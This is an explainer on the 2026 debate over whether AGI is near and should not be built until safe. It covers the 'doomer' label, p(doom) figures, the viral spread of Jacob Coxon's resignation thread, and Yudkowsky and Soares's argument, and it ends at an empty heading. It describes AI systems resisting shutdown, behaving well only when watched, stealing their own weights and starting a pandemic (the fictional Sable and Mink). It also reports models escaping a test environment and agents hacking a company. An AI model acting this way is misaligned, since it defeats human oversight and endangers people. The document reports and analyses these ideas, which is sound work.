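# The public debate over whether AGI is near and should wait until it is safe

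## What is claimed, and who is called a doomer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Some researchers, engineers and campaigners think that companies may build it within a few years, that it could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and that nobody should build it before knowing how to make it safe. Their opponents call them "doomers", and so do some people who share their views. Specialists had argued about these claims among themselves for about two decades. In September 2026, the debate reached the White House and the evening news after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic.

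### The basic terms

There is no agreed threshold for AGI. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which reprints the opening of Garrison Lovely's December 2025 article for MIT Technology Review, calls AGI "a slippery concept" and describes it as technology that can do whatever humans can do, and better. Superintelligence is a further stage, in which AI far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. That term has no precise definition either, as the journalist Jesse Singal acknowledges in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, which goes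 well beyond most definitions of AGI. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive, so two people whose timelines differ by years may be forecasting different things.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers, or humanity, intend. This is hard because developers train modern systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line. Amodei compares training to growing something. In a well-known thought experiment about how alignment could fail, someone tells a superintelligent machine to make as many paper clips as possible, and without malice it eventually turns all the matter on Earth, including people, into paper clips. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, an explainer from September 2026, classes such cases as loss of control. The other main fear is misuse, such as a person using a capable AI to design a new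 virus.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its own future. A cyberattack on the power grid could kill many people without being existential, provided society recovered. If people handed one decision after another to machines and could not take any back, that would count as existential even if everyone lived comfortably and nobody died.

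### Three claims that people run together

The warning is that AGI may come soon, that it could be catastrophic, and that therefore nobody should build it until researchers have solved the safety problem. Debaters tend to attack or defend these three claims together, but each has supporters who reject at least one of the others.

The Statement on Superintelligence, a public appeal from October 2025, combines all three. It notes that leading companies aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade, lists extinction among the dangers, and calls for a prohibition on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The physicist Max Tegmark, who promoted the appeal, offered it to the heads of all the American companies that build the most capable models, but none of them signed it.

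Amodei thinks powerful AI is probably near and certainly dangerous, but he is building it anyway. In his January essay, he wrote that it was perhaps one to two years away and compared it to the gravest national-security threat in a century. He also judged humanity's odds good if people act carefully, and called for limited rules while evidence accumulates. Companies in this position give further reasons, according to the Hindustan Times explainer: many of their people think superintelligence is inevitable, that the only open questions are who controls it and for what, and that the United States would be better than an authoritarian state. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that the leaders of rival labs agreed in the week after Coxon's resignation that it was time to slow down, though that falls short of waiting until AGI is safe. Even colleagues with similar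 fears can disagree about what to do. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone while still working at the company.

People can also think AGI is dangerous without thinking it is close. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Lovely that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that even a chance of AGI within 30 years would justify putting many people to work on the problem. After OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointed many users in August 2025, David Sacks, then the Trump administration's "AI czar", declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said that events had effectively disproved the notion of imminent AGI. If they were right about the timing, there was less reason to worry about the next few years,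 but AGI could still be dangerous when it arrived.

Some technologists expect superintelligence and look forward to it. Singal describes people in and around Silicon Valley who foresee an age of peace and abundance, and notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the "godfather" of the doomer camp, was once one of the optimists. The title of Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains no date.

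Some critics doubt both that AGI is near and that it would be catastrophic, but still want regulation. Lovely writes that people in AI ethics tend to think others have overstated the speed of progress, and have often dismissed AGI as science fiction or a scam. They are concerned with harm that is already happening. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich.

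Believing that AGI is dangerous is therefore not enough to conclude that it should not be built. One must also believe that a halt would hold, and that the time gained would make AI safer without simply giving a rival the lead. When reporters asked President Trump in September 2026 whether he had any concerns about extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any," according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*. His stated concern was that the country would be "in a very bad position" if it failed to win the AI race with China.

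### From peak oil to AI

The word "doomer" was in use before it was applied to AI. Barry Popik, who collects dated quotations for American words and phrases, finds it only rarely before 2005, when it caught on in message boards about peak oil, the point at which world oil production begins its final decline. On 23 February of that year, one user sorted fellow posters into optimists, moderates and doomers, defining doomers as people who thought it was all over for the human race. A month later, another user told a prolific poster who had claimed the label, "You are a fighter, not a doomer," reasoning that nobody who thought all effort futile would go to so much trouble.

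The fatalist sense became the dominant one, at least for a while. In 2018 users of the anonymous message board 4chan drew the doomer as a man in his twenties, with a dark beanie and a cigarette, who had stopped trying. The following year the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in *The New Yorker* that people should stop pretending they could avert climate catastrophe, and commentary on the essay introduced the word to readers who had never seen 4chan. Some climate scientists came to regard doomers as a menace. Michael Mann said that "doomist" writing led to the same inaction as outright denial of climate change. So by the time people applied the label to AI, calling someone a doomer already meant accusing them of having given up and encouraging others to do the same.

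That happened on a large scale after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Matteo Wong's article *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) describes the doomers going mainstream "practically overnight". In the spring of 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A loose enough definition of "doomer" includes these three, who are among the people doing most to build AGI. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* used the word that loosely and listed Altman first, as "Exhibit A" of what it called AI panic marketing.

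### What the label does in an argument

An online explainer, *What is an "AI doomer"?*, distinguishes three beliefs that the word can refer to. Many researchers and heads of labs think human extinction is plausible enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it. Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded, think it is highly probable but still worth resisting. Fatalists think it is inevitable and resistance is pointless. The explainer adds that "doomer" often means a fatalist in discussions of climate change, but that few people are fatalists about AI.

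Lumping these together helps their critics. Fatalism is easy to rebut, since nobody can show that disaster is certain, and a critic who has rebutted it may seem to have also answered the more modest claim that the present course is dangerous. Amodei's essay runs some of this risk. He warns against "doomerism", meaning the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", and more broadly a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI. He then ascribes to many doomers the theory that training powerful AI will inevitably produce systems that seek power. Yet a person can hold that theory without being a fatalist, because if today's methods lead to disaster, the obvious remedy is to stop using them.

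In American politics, the meaning of "doomer" has shifted further, from what people believe to whose side they are on. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Sacks has portrayed the alarm as the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Trump, whom Basu describes as an accelerationist (someone who wants AI developed as fast as possible) from the start, grouped AI doomerism with the Russia investigation and climate change as "hoaxes." This kind of accusation is about motives and has little to do with whether anyone's estimate of the danger is right.

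Many people labelled doomers would rather call themselves advocates for AI safety, according to Obsolete. Yudkowsky tried "AI notkilleveryoneism", which never caught on, and critics have protested, with some justification, that they need some name for the movement. Others object that the label turns a forecast, which should change with new evidence, into an identity that people defend. Coxon told the reporters whose profile appeared in Hindustan Times, "I'm definitely a doomer", if the word means someone who thinks "we're going to die if we don't change what we're doing", though the peak-oil poster of 2005 would have called such a person a fighter.

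### P(doom)

People who discuss these risks often ask one another for their p(doom), the probability they give that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to write the term, in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalists, an online community devoted to clearer reasoning. Tyler, who was not a doomer, asked why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suggested that frightening an audience might just be good marketing. The term remained insiders' shorthand until 2023, when well-known scientists began to warn about AI in public.

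A p(doom) figure is a person's degree of belief that a catastrophe will happen, not that one is unavoidable, despite the word "doom". *What is "p(doom)"?* explains that someone who says 20% does not mean that doom has followed in a fifth of some set of past cases.

In his 2024 essay *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King urged people worried about AI to drop the term because it has so many readings. It can mean the probability that AI kills us within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after AGI if AGI arrives, or shortly after superintelligence if that arrives. For example, someone who sees a 50% chance of AGI within ten years, and a 20% chance that catastrophe promptly follows if it comes, can honestly give a p(doom) of 20%, on condition that AGI arrives, or of about 10% for the coming decade (0.5 × 0.2). Their figure for the whole century would be higher than 10%, because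 AGI would have longer to appear.

Published figures differ in these ways. Hubinger's "over 10%" covers the next decade, whereas a 2023 survey of AI researchers covered the next hundred years. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has estimated about a 50% chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but about a 20% chance of an AI takeover. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has said that his personal impression is more than 50%, but that he lowers it to 10 to 20% after allowing for the views of others.

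Estimates of the risk also depend on an assumption, usually unstated, about what people will do about the danger. Someone who expects governments to step in may give a low figure while agreeing with Coxon about how deadly the present course is.

### The main positions

- Supporters of prohibition until safe hold that nobody should build superintelligence before it meets stated safety conditions, however long that takes.
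- Supporters of a controlled pace hold that powerful AI is dangerous but worth building, and that careful developers should build it under rules and slow down when the evidence calls for it.
- Gradualists hold that AI will change a great deal, but slowly enough for people and institutions to adapt.
- Accelerationists hold that the benefits outweigh the risks and that delay would squander them, or give China the lead.
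- Critics of the warnings hold that talk of extinction itself does harm, by distracting from present damage or by helping the largest companies to obtain rules that suit them.

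## How the warning reached a mass audience

### A book and the forums around it

Before 2022, people who feared superintelligence wrote mostly for one another. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009, and its users spent much of their time discussing whether anyone could control a machine far smarter than its makers. In 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought the question to general readers in *Superintelligence*. He argued that such a machine could decide humanity's fate, much as humans now decide the fate of gorillas.

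Bostrom's book sold well for a work of philosophy, and some of its readers were wealthy or ran companies. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter that August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Altman praised it on his blog early in 2015, and that December he and Musk were among the founders of OpenAI. The book also reached younger readers. According to a Hindustan Times profile, Coxon came across it at school in Oxford, and it helped form his fear of rogue AI. After university he became involved with London's rationalists, and in 2023 he joined OpenAI.

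### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and analysts estimated that it had 100 million users within about two months. People warning about AI no longer had to ask the public to imagine the technology, because millions had now talked to it.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark leads, published an open letter calling on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, were among the first to sign, and more than 30,000 people eventually did. The press covered the letter widely, but no lab stopped.

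A week later Yudkowsky explained in *Time* that he had not signed the letter because it asked for too little. He expected that if anyone built superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, and wanted states to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre to enforce it. The article brought the view at the extreme end of the specialist debate to a general readership. The next day, a Fox News reporter raised it with the White House press secretary, and people in the briefing room laughed.

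Hinton's warning carried an insider's authority because modern AI rests partly on his work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, recounts that Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had once thought general AI was decades away but no longer thought so.

The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction at the end of that month. It was one sentence long and proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about what to do could all sign it, including heads of labs who had ignored the request for a pause. Hundreds of scientists and industry figures signed, according to AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026). Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues judge in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that the statement seems to have won more attention from the public and the press than any other effort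 to warn the public up to late 2025.

The same researchers found little sign of deep public interest. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout, despite the pause letter, the one-sentence statement and Britain's international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose after news stories about young people who had killed themselves following long conversations with chatbots. Trippenbach and three co-authors, two of them from the Seismic Foundation, were arguing that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, and the finding helped their case. "AI extinction" is also a specialist's phrase, and a frightened person might search for something else. Still, if millions of people had looked the subject up after the news in May 2023, those figures should have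 shown some increase.

### Official interest cools

For a while governments took the warning more seriously than the public did. Representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley that acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm. Two weeks later OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, then took him back within days. Lichtenberg writes that to much of the public this looked like an internal company drama. The same was true of the departures in May 2024 of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had led its work on controlling superintelligence with Sutskever. Leike's post on X saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" drew 6.1 million views.

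By February 2025 the mood among officials had changed. The French hosts of a successor to the Bletchley meeting named it the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told delegates there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same week.

### The subject returns in 2025

The campaigners' next attempts were better suited to a general audience. In April 2025 a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over safety concerns, published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story. Vance said in an interview that he had read it. Trippenbach and colleagues grant that it briefly won attention, but doubt that readers with a poor feel for exponential growth found it believable. In September Yudkowsky and Soares's book became a bestseller. People well outside the technology world signed the October appeal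 for a ban on superintelligence, including Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Prince Harry.

The warning was therefore reaching more kinds of people, though apparently few who had never thought about it before. "The message never broke containment until now," Soares said in September 2026, a year after the book came out.

In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team with a warning that "the world is in peril". That month, the investor Matt Shumer published an essay on X called *Something Big Is Happening*. He opened it by asking readers to think back to February 2020, just before the pandemic, according to *Gândirea apocaliptică*, Antena 3's Romanian version of a *New York Times* essay. In March, a documentary on AI risk by the Oscar-winning director Daniel Roher came out to mixed reviews and had less effect than he had expected. In July, more than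 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a test environment. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist.

### The thread of 8 September 2026

On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years of working on pretraining there and at OpenAI. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous quantities of text, images and code. Coxon was not on a safety team. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

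Coxon's most widely shared claim was that people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that senior people who sounded measured in the press were frightened in private. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* gives most of the thread, including his comparison of his two employers. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he said, but they were racing to get there first because they trusted nobody else to be responsible. Coxon thought no private company should make that gamble.

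He was more careful in interviews. He told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", because current models were not intelligent enough to outwit humanity. He was worried about systems that improved themselves faster than people could supervise them, and told *The Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He answered "No, not yet" when *WIRED* asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners.

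Sacks complained that the press treated a forecast as if it were a disclosure. Coxon had not exposed any hidden incident, and he partly agrees with Sacks. He rejects the word "whistleblower" and says he only repeated in public what researchers discuss among themselves.

Eighty-three minutes after the thread appeared, Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and gave the estimate of more than 10% within a decade that was later widely reported in headlines. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the rest of his reply. Hubinger did not doubt the company's effort, but wrote that it still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and that he was not confident it was on course to find one. His reply was important because Coxon, who by most accounts had been at Anthropic for about four months, was describing what other people believed,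 and Hubinger, who was in charge of the relevant research, confirmed it under his own name. This is good evidence of what people at Anthropic believe, though it does not establish whether they are right.

Others at Anthropic joined in. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk califica las advertencias sobre la IA como “operación psicológica”* (2026). Anna Wang, who works on AGI safety, said that many colleagues wanted to slow down. Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Six days earlier, Benton had announced that he was leaving Anthropic's safety team for METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI systems could cause serious harm. He did not leave in protest. He and Coxon had once been on the same British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

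None of this was new in substance. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman pointed out in CNN's *'Gambling with our lives'* that Anthropic began when employees worried about safety left OpenAI.

### How far it travelled

Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported that the thread had more than 115 million views by the next day. A newsletter sympathetic to Sacks, amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, puts the figure at more than 123 million after 24 hours. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) puts it at over 170 million by 25 September. If these numbers are right, around seven in ten of those views came on the first day. A view on X means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, and one person can account for several.

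Other signs suggest that people took an active interest. *America's great AI freakout has begun*, a *Wall Street Journal* report from that week carried by Hindustan Times, describes a more than tenfold rise in visits to Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI, a record for that page. Soares's publisher told him that he had sold more books on the Wednesday than he usually did in a week. Palisade Research, a safety non-profit funded mainly by grants, received several donations from individuals, including one of $40,000. The talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel wondered on air why people were not taking the subject more seriously, and the singer Sheryl Crow asked how leaders could "choose their trillions over their own children". Two parents stopped a congressman at his daughter's field hockey game in New Jersey to ask what was going on.

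Not everyone who heard the warning believed it. A counsellor in Detroit sent Coxon's CNN interview to her group chats, where a few friends agreed with her and others thought she was being odd. At an event in the San Francisco Bay Area that Thursday, an executive coach talked to about a dozen chief executives, and none of them took the threat to humanity seriously.

Google searches for "will AI kill us all" rose by more than 5,000% from August to September, according to Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?*. Searches for water purification tablets and for how to make stone tools rose by more than 500% over a month. The article draws on a report by Nibble, a learning app that stands to benefit when people want to learn survival skills. The percentages may also look dramatic because few people were searching for these terms to begin with, which is probable given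 what Trippenbach and colleagues had found a year before.

Absolute search numbers are harder to find. The News International's *AI anxiety rankings* reports a marketing study by VIP-Grinders, which used Google's tool for advertisers to analyze 47 search terms. The study estimated 45,600 US searches a year for "superintelligence", against roughly 250,000 for "AI in healthcare". People asked whether AI would take over the world almost five times as often as they asked whether it would take their job. These figures should be treated with caution because the study's totals do not fit together. California, New York and Texas alone account for 1.08 million of the 1.13 million searches it reports nationwide. Annual figures would also obscure a surge that lasted a few weeks. They still suggest that, over a year, Americans search for superintelligence much less often than for AI in healthcare.

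### The charge that it was coordinated

Musk wrote on X that the resignation looked like a set-up, and later called it a psychological operation prepared long in advance. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, thought the posts and reactions looked choreographed. Neither offered proof, according to a *Forbes* account relayed in Infobae's *Elon Musk cuestiona al investigador que renunció a Anthropic* (2026). Musk had his own interests, since he owns X and founded xAI, a rival of Anthropic. Coxon replied with a selfie and said he was real and meant what he wrote.

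Parker Thayer, a researcher at the conservative Capital Research Center, did look for evidence. The *Journal* had published its exclusive at 7:46 p.m. Eastern time, 18 minutes before the thread went up, so someone had briefed the paper in advance. Three professional advocates shared the thread within its first 15 minutes: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, and Kokotajlo. An employee of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation of Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, shared it about 27 minutes in. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) adds that Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, another Moskovitz organisation.

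Funding connects several of these people. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended $516,000 for Encode and more than $2 million for Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Amuse on X, which describes these connections, concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone to post.

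Coxon has confirmed part of the story. He told CNN that he drafted the thread in a shared document with a friend and asked others to repost it, hoping it would go a little viral. He told *The Washington Post* that a group chat of about ten people helped spread it, but that he had not worked with any organisation before posting.

Coxon's denial on Fox News was broader. When Bret Baier asked him on 9 September whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward, he said, "Not at all." The news site Pirate Wires later reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, was trying to book an interview for him that same day. Two people with direct knowledge told the site that the firm was working with him. DEY. also represents Yudkowsky. Neither Coxon nor the firm responded to the site's requests for comment. If the report is accurate, his answer to Baier was misleading at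 best. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* observes that this does not show that he made up his warnings, and notes that DEY.'s clients have also included Timnit Gebru. Gebru is a prominent critic of the extinction warnings, which suggests that the firm is not dedicated to promoting them.

Goertzel (2026), a researcher who wants to build AGI, makes a more interesting version of the charge in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. He accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt, but thinks Coxon was a committed doomer before he joined either company and timed his warning with help from effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that has put a good deal of money into AI safety. Bostrom's book, the London rationalists and the scholarship fit that account, but Coxon's behaviour at work fits it less well. A former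 colleague at OpenAI remembered him as a "normal researcher" with ordinary concerns, and a friend who urged him to give up pretraining because it was dangerous failed to persuade him. He seems to have known the argument for years before he acted on it.

Coxon has no obvious financial motive. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still owns shares in OpenAI.

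He had help with the launch, and most of the first people to spread his words already agreed with them. Both are true of most successful campaigns. This doesn't show that ten friends and a publicist can produce 170 million views, and Coxon makes the same point, saying that "a response like this is not the sort of thing anyone can manufacture."

### Why this warning spread

The best evidence comes from comparing the thread with similar posts that did as well or worse. Lichtenberg collected the figures for Leike and Sharma. The figure for Shumer comes from *AI could kill all humans!* by Stewartson (2026), a hostile critic who says Shumer, an investor, used a chatbot to write his essay.

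| Date | Who | Position | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | Led safety research at OpenAI | 6.1 million |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Safeguards team at Anthropic | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| February 2026 | Matt Shumer | Investor, outside the big labs | Well over 100 million |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher, Anthropic | Over 170 million in 17 days |

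Coxon's position as an insider does not explain much of his reach by itself. Leike and Sharma were insiders too, with more direct knowledge of safety work than Coxon, and they reached a small fraction of his audience. Shumer was not an insider, and he reached far more people than Sharma in the same month. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) stresses one advantage that insiders do have, which is that they see models the companies have not yet released. Coxon differed from earlier insiders in that serving colleagues backed him within hours. The thread was already spreading by then, so it is hard to say how much of its reach they added.

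The wording may have mattered more than Lichtenberg suggests when he calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's warning. Leike complained about a company's priorities, while Coxon told readers that the people building AI thought it might kill them, and gave a date.

Recent incidents made the claim easier to believe. Over the summer the public learned that OpenAI's agents had hacked the company Hugging Face. All three issues of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* between 4 August and 1 September led with escaped models or AI-assisted cyberattacks. A software executive told the *Journal* that the hack and the Anthropic posts together had changed what his customers asked about. But the July letter drew no comparable reaction, even though it came directly after the OpenAI escape and many of its more than 1,100 signatories were insiders far more senior than Coxon.

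Of the possible explanations for the warning's reach, leaps in AI ability are the hardest to assess, because one of the biggest came on the same day as the warning. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that on 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, concerning the equations that describe how fluids move. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had urged the industry to slow down. Coxon himself appealed to progress that everyone had witnessed. Shumer's essay shows that AI progress could attract a huge audience without a resignation or a threat of extinction by 2030. The view counts don't show how many of Coxon's readers had heard about the mathematics.

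The organised network was not new either. Advocates had spent years promoting the message with books, letters and a good deal of money, and by Soares's own account it had reached only people who were already interested. The network can explain why Coxon's thread spread quickly at first from an account with almost no history, but not why this message reached a mass audience when so many of the network's earlier ones had not, unless the fast start was itself the reason.

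Lichtenberg's preferred explanation is public feeling. Opinion in the United States turned against data centres between February and March 2026, and by September 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought that building them rapidly was not a good thing. There was hardly any such resentment when Hinton and Leike spoke out. This is a good explanation of why 2026 differed from 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't explain why, when Sharma and Shumer addressed the same public in February 2026, one had perhaps a hundred times the audience of the other.

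Luck could explain that gap. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on availability cascades, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so more of them repeat it. Small early differences, such as which account shares a post first, can then decide whether it reaches thousands or millions. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence either way about whether he was right. If there was a cascade, the ten friends and three advocates may have mattered a great deal after all, even though they could not have produced the response on purpose.

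The comparisons therefore suggest that neither an insider, an incident nor an organised network was enough on its own, and that an outsider could do nearly as well as Coxon. They cannot show how much each cause contributed, because the causes were all present on one Tuesday evening. That would require minute-by-minute data on which accounts spread the thread to strangers and when X's recommendation system began to promote it. X holds that data, and Musk produced none of it when he called the episode a psychological operation.

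## The case for not building it until it is safe

Coxon told the public that people building AI were frightened, but his thread gave little of their reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares had set it out a year earlier in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue, as Yudkowsky had in *Time* in 2023, that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods and understanding would kill everyone. They were not describing any system that existed when they wrote.

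### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from the fact that developers train modern AI instead of programming its behaviour. To make a large language model, engineers set up billions of numbers, called weights, and run an algorithm that adjusts them for months while the model processes trillions of words. Nobody can look at 500 billion numbers and see what behaviour they will produce, as Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The two authors call such systems "grown, not crafted" and compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but not how its DNA will shape its behaviour. Specialists seldom dispute this lack of understanding. *The Problem*, a shorter version of the case from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who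 study the insides of these models and agree that they do not understand how the models work.

The next premise is that training gives a system goals, though not reliably the intended ones. A system has a goal in this sense if it behaves as though it wants something, whether or not it has feelings. The chess program Stockfish behaves as though it wants to win, because it protects its queen and changes its plans when an opponent blocks them. A system that can finish long tasks full of obstacles needs the same persistence, and companies train for it because customers will pay for it. They have a harder time controlling what the system ends up pursuing. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, yet their descendants love ice cream and use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to develop similar drives, which lead to helpful behaviour during training but not elsewhere.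 One of their fictional examples, which Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* retells, is a chatbot called Mink whose makers train it to keep users engaged. Once Mink is powerful enough, it kills people because artificial chat partners suit it better.

Researchers divide this problem into outer alignment, which means choosing a goal that would be safe for a very capable system to pursue, and inner alignment, which means getting any chosen goal into the system. MIRI thinks inner alignment is the more basic difficulty, and that developers are so far from solving it that they could not make a superintelligence pursue even a badly specified goal.

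A system with the wrong goals would also have reason to resist correction. Rewriting its goals or switching it off would make those goals less likely to be achieved, so it would treat both as obstacles, even without fearing death or hating humans. While it was still weak, it would have reason to behave well under observation. MIRI concludes that no amount of good behaviour in tests can show what a system would do if it had a real chance to take over.

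The AI might then succeed. MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, or about 200 years of thought every week. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow these scientists down, but expects them to find ways to need fewer experiments. Three chapters of the book follow a fictional AI called Sable, which steals a copy of its own weights, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. People would die because the AI could use the energy and materials they live on, or because they might build a rival to it.

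Finally, nobody could undo the first such failure. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it go wrong and fixing it. They could do that with AI systems too weak to overpower humanity, but the safeguards would have to work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, whose faults often appear only when it is too far away to repair.

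The argument needs all five premises to be true, so modest doubts about each add up. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 80%, assuming the ones before it are true, ends up at about 33% for the whole argument (0.8⁵), which is still frighteningly high. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not act aggressively, which would require about 98% for each premise. They would reply that disaster does not depend on one chain of events, because most goals a superintelligence might have would be fatal to humans.

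### From danger to "do not build it"

If superintelligence is as likely to cause human extinction as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, that is almost enough reason by itself for nobody to build it. They would still consider it a tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. Some people object that, during a delay, people would die whom a superintelligence could have cured. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that a rushed superintelligence would kill those same people, and that medical research can continue in the meantime with the help of narrower AI.

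That answer is less convincing at lower estimates of the risk. Someone who puts it at 10% also has to believe that waiting would do less harm than it prevents. About 8.3 billion people are alive, and some 60 million die each year. For a rough calculation, suppose that waiting would halve the risk and that a superintelligence that went well would end all those deaths at once, which is the assumption most favorable to building it soon. Waiting would then save an expected 3.7 billion lives if the risk is 90%, equal to about 62 years of deaths, but 415 million if the risk is 10%, equal to about seven years of deaths.

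*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by MIRI's governance researchers, opens by asking how governments should respond even if the risk were "only" 10%. It proposes a delay that could last decades. On the figures above, a 10% risk would justify a delay of several years. Justifying decades at that level of risk requires another argument, such as the value of the future generations that extinction would prevent, or doubt that any machine could end death overnight. Both are reasonable, but neither comes from the book's argument about alignment.

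Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and puts his own p(doom) below 25%, thinks it is hard to get the chance of the full disaster within a decade below 5 to 10%. But he also points out that people hear many warnings of that kind, and that heeding them all would have meant upending society dozens of times. Fear of overpopulation led to the forced sterilisation of millions. Ignoring warnings can go badly too, as it did in early 2020 when commentators called a Covid pandemic speculative. Alexander thinks AI deserves more concern than most such threats, but admits that he has no conclusive argument for treating it differently.

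### The October 2025 statement

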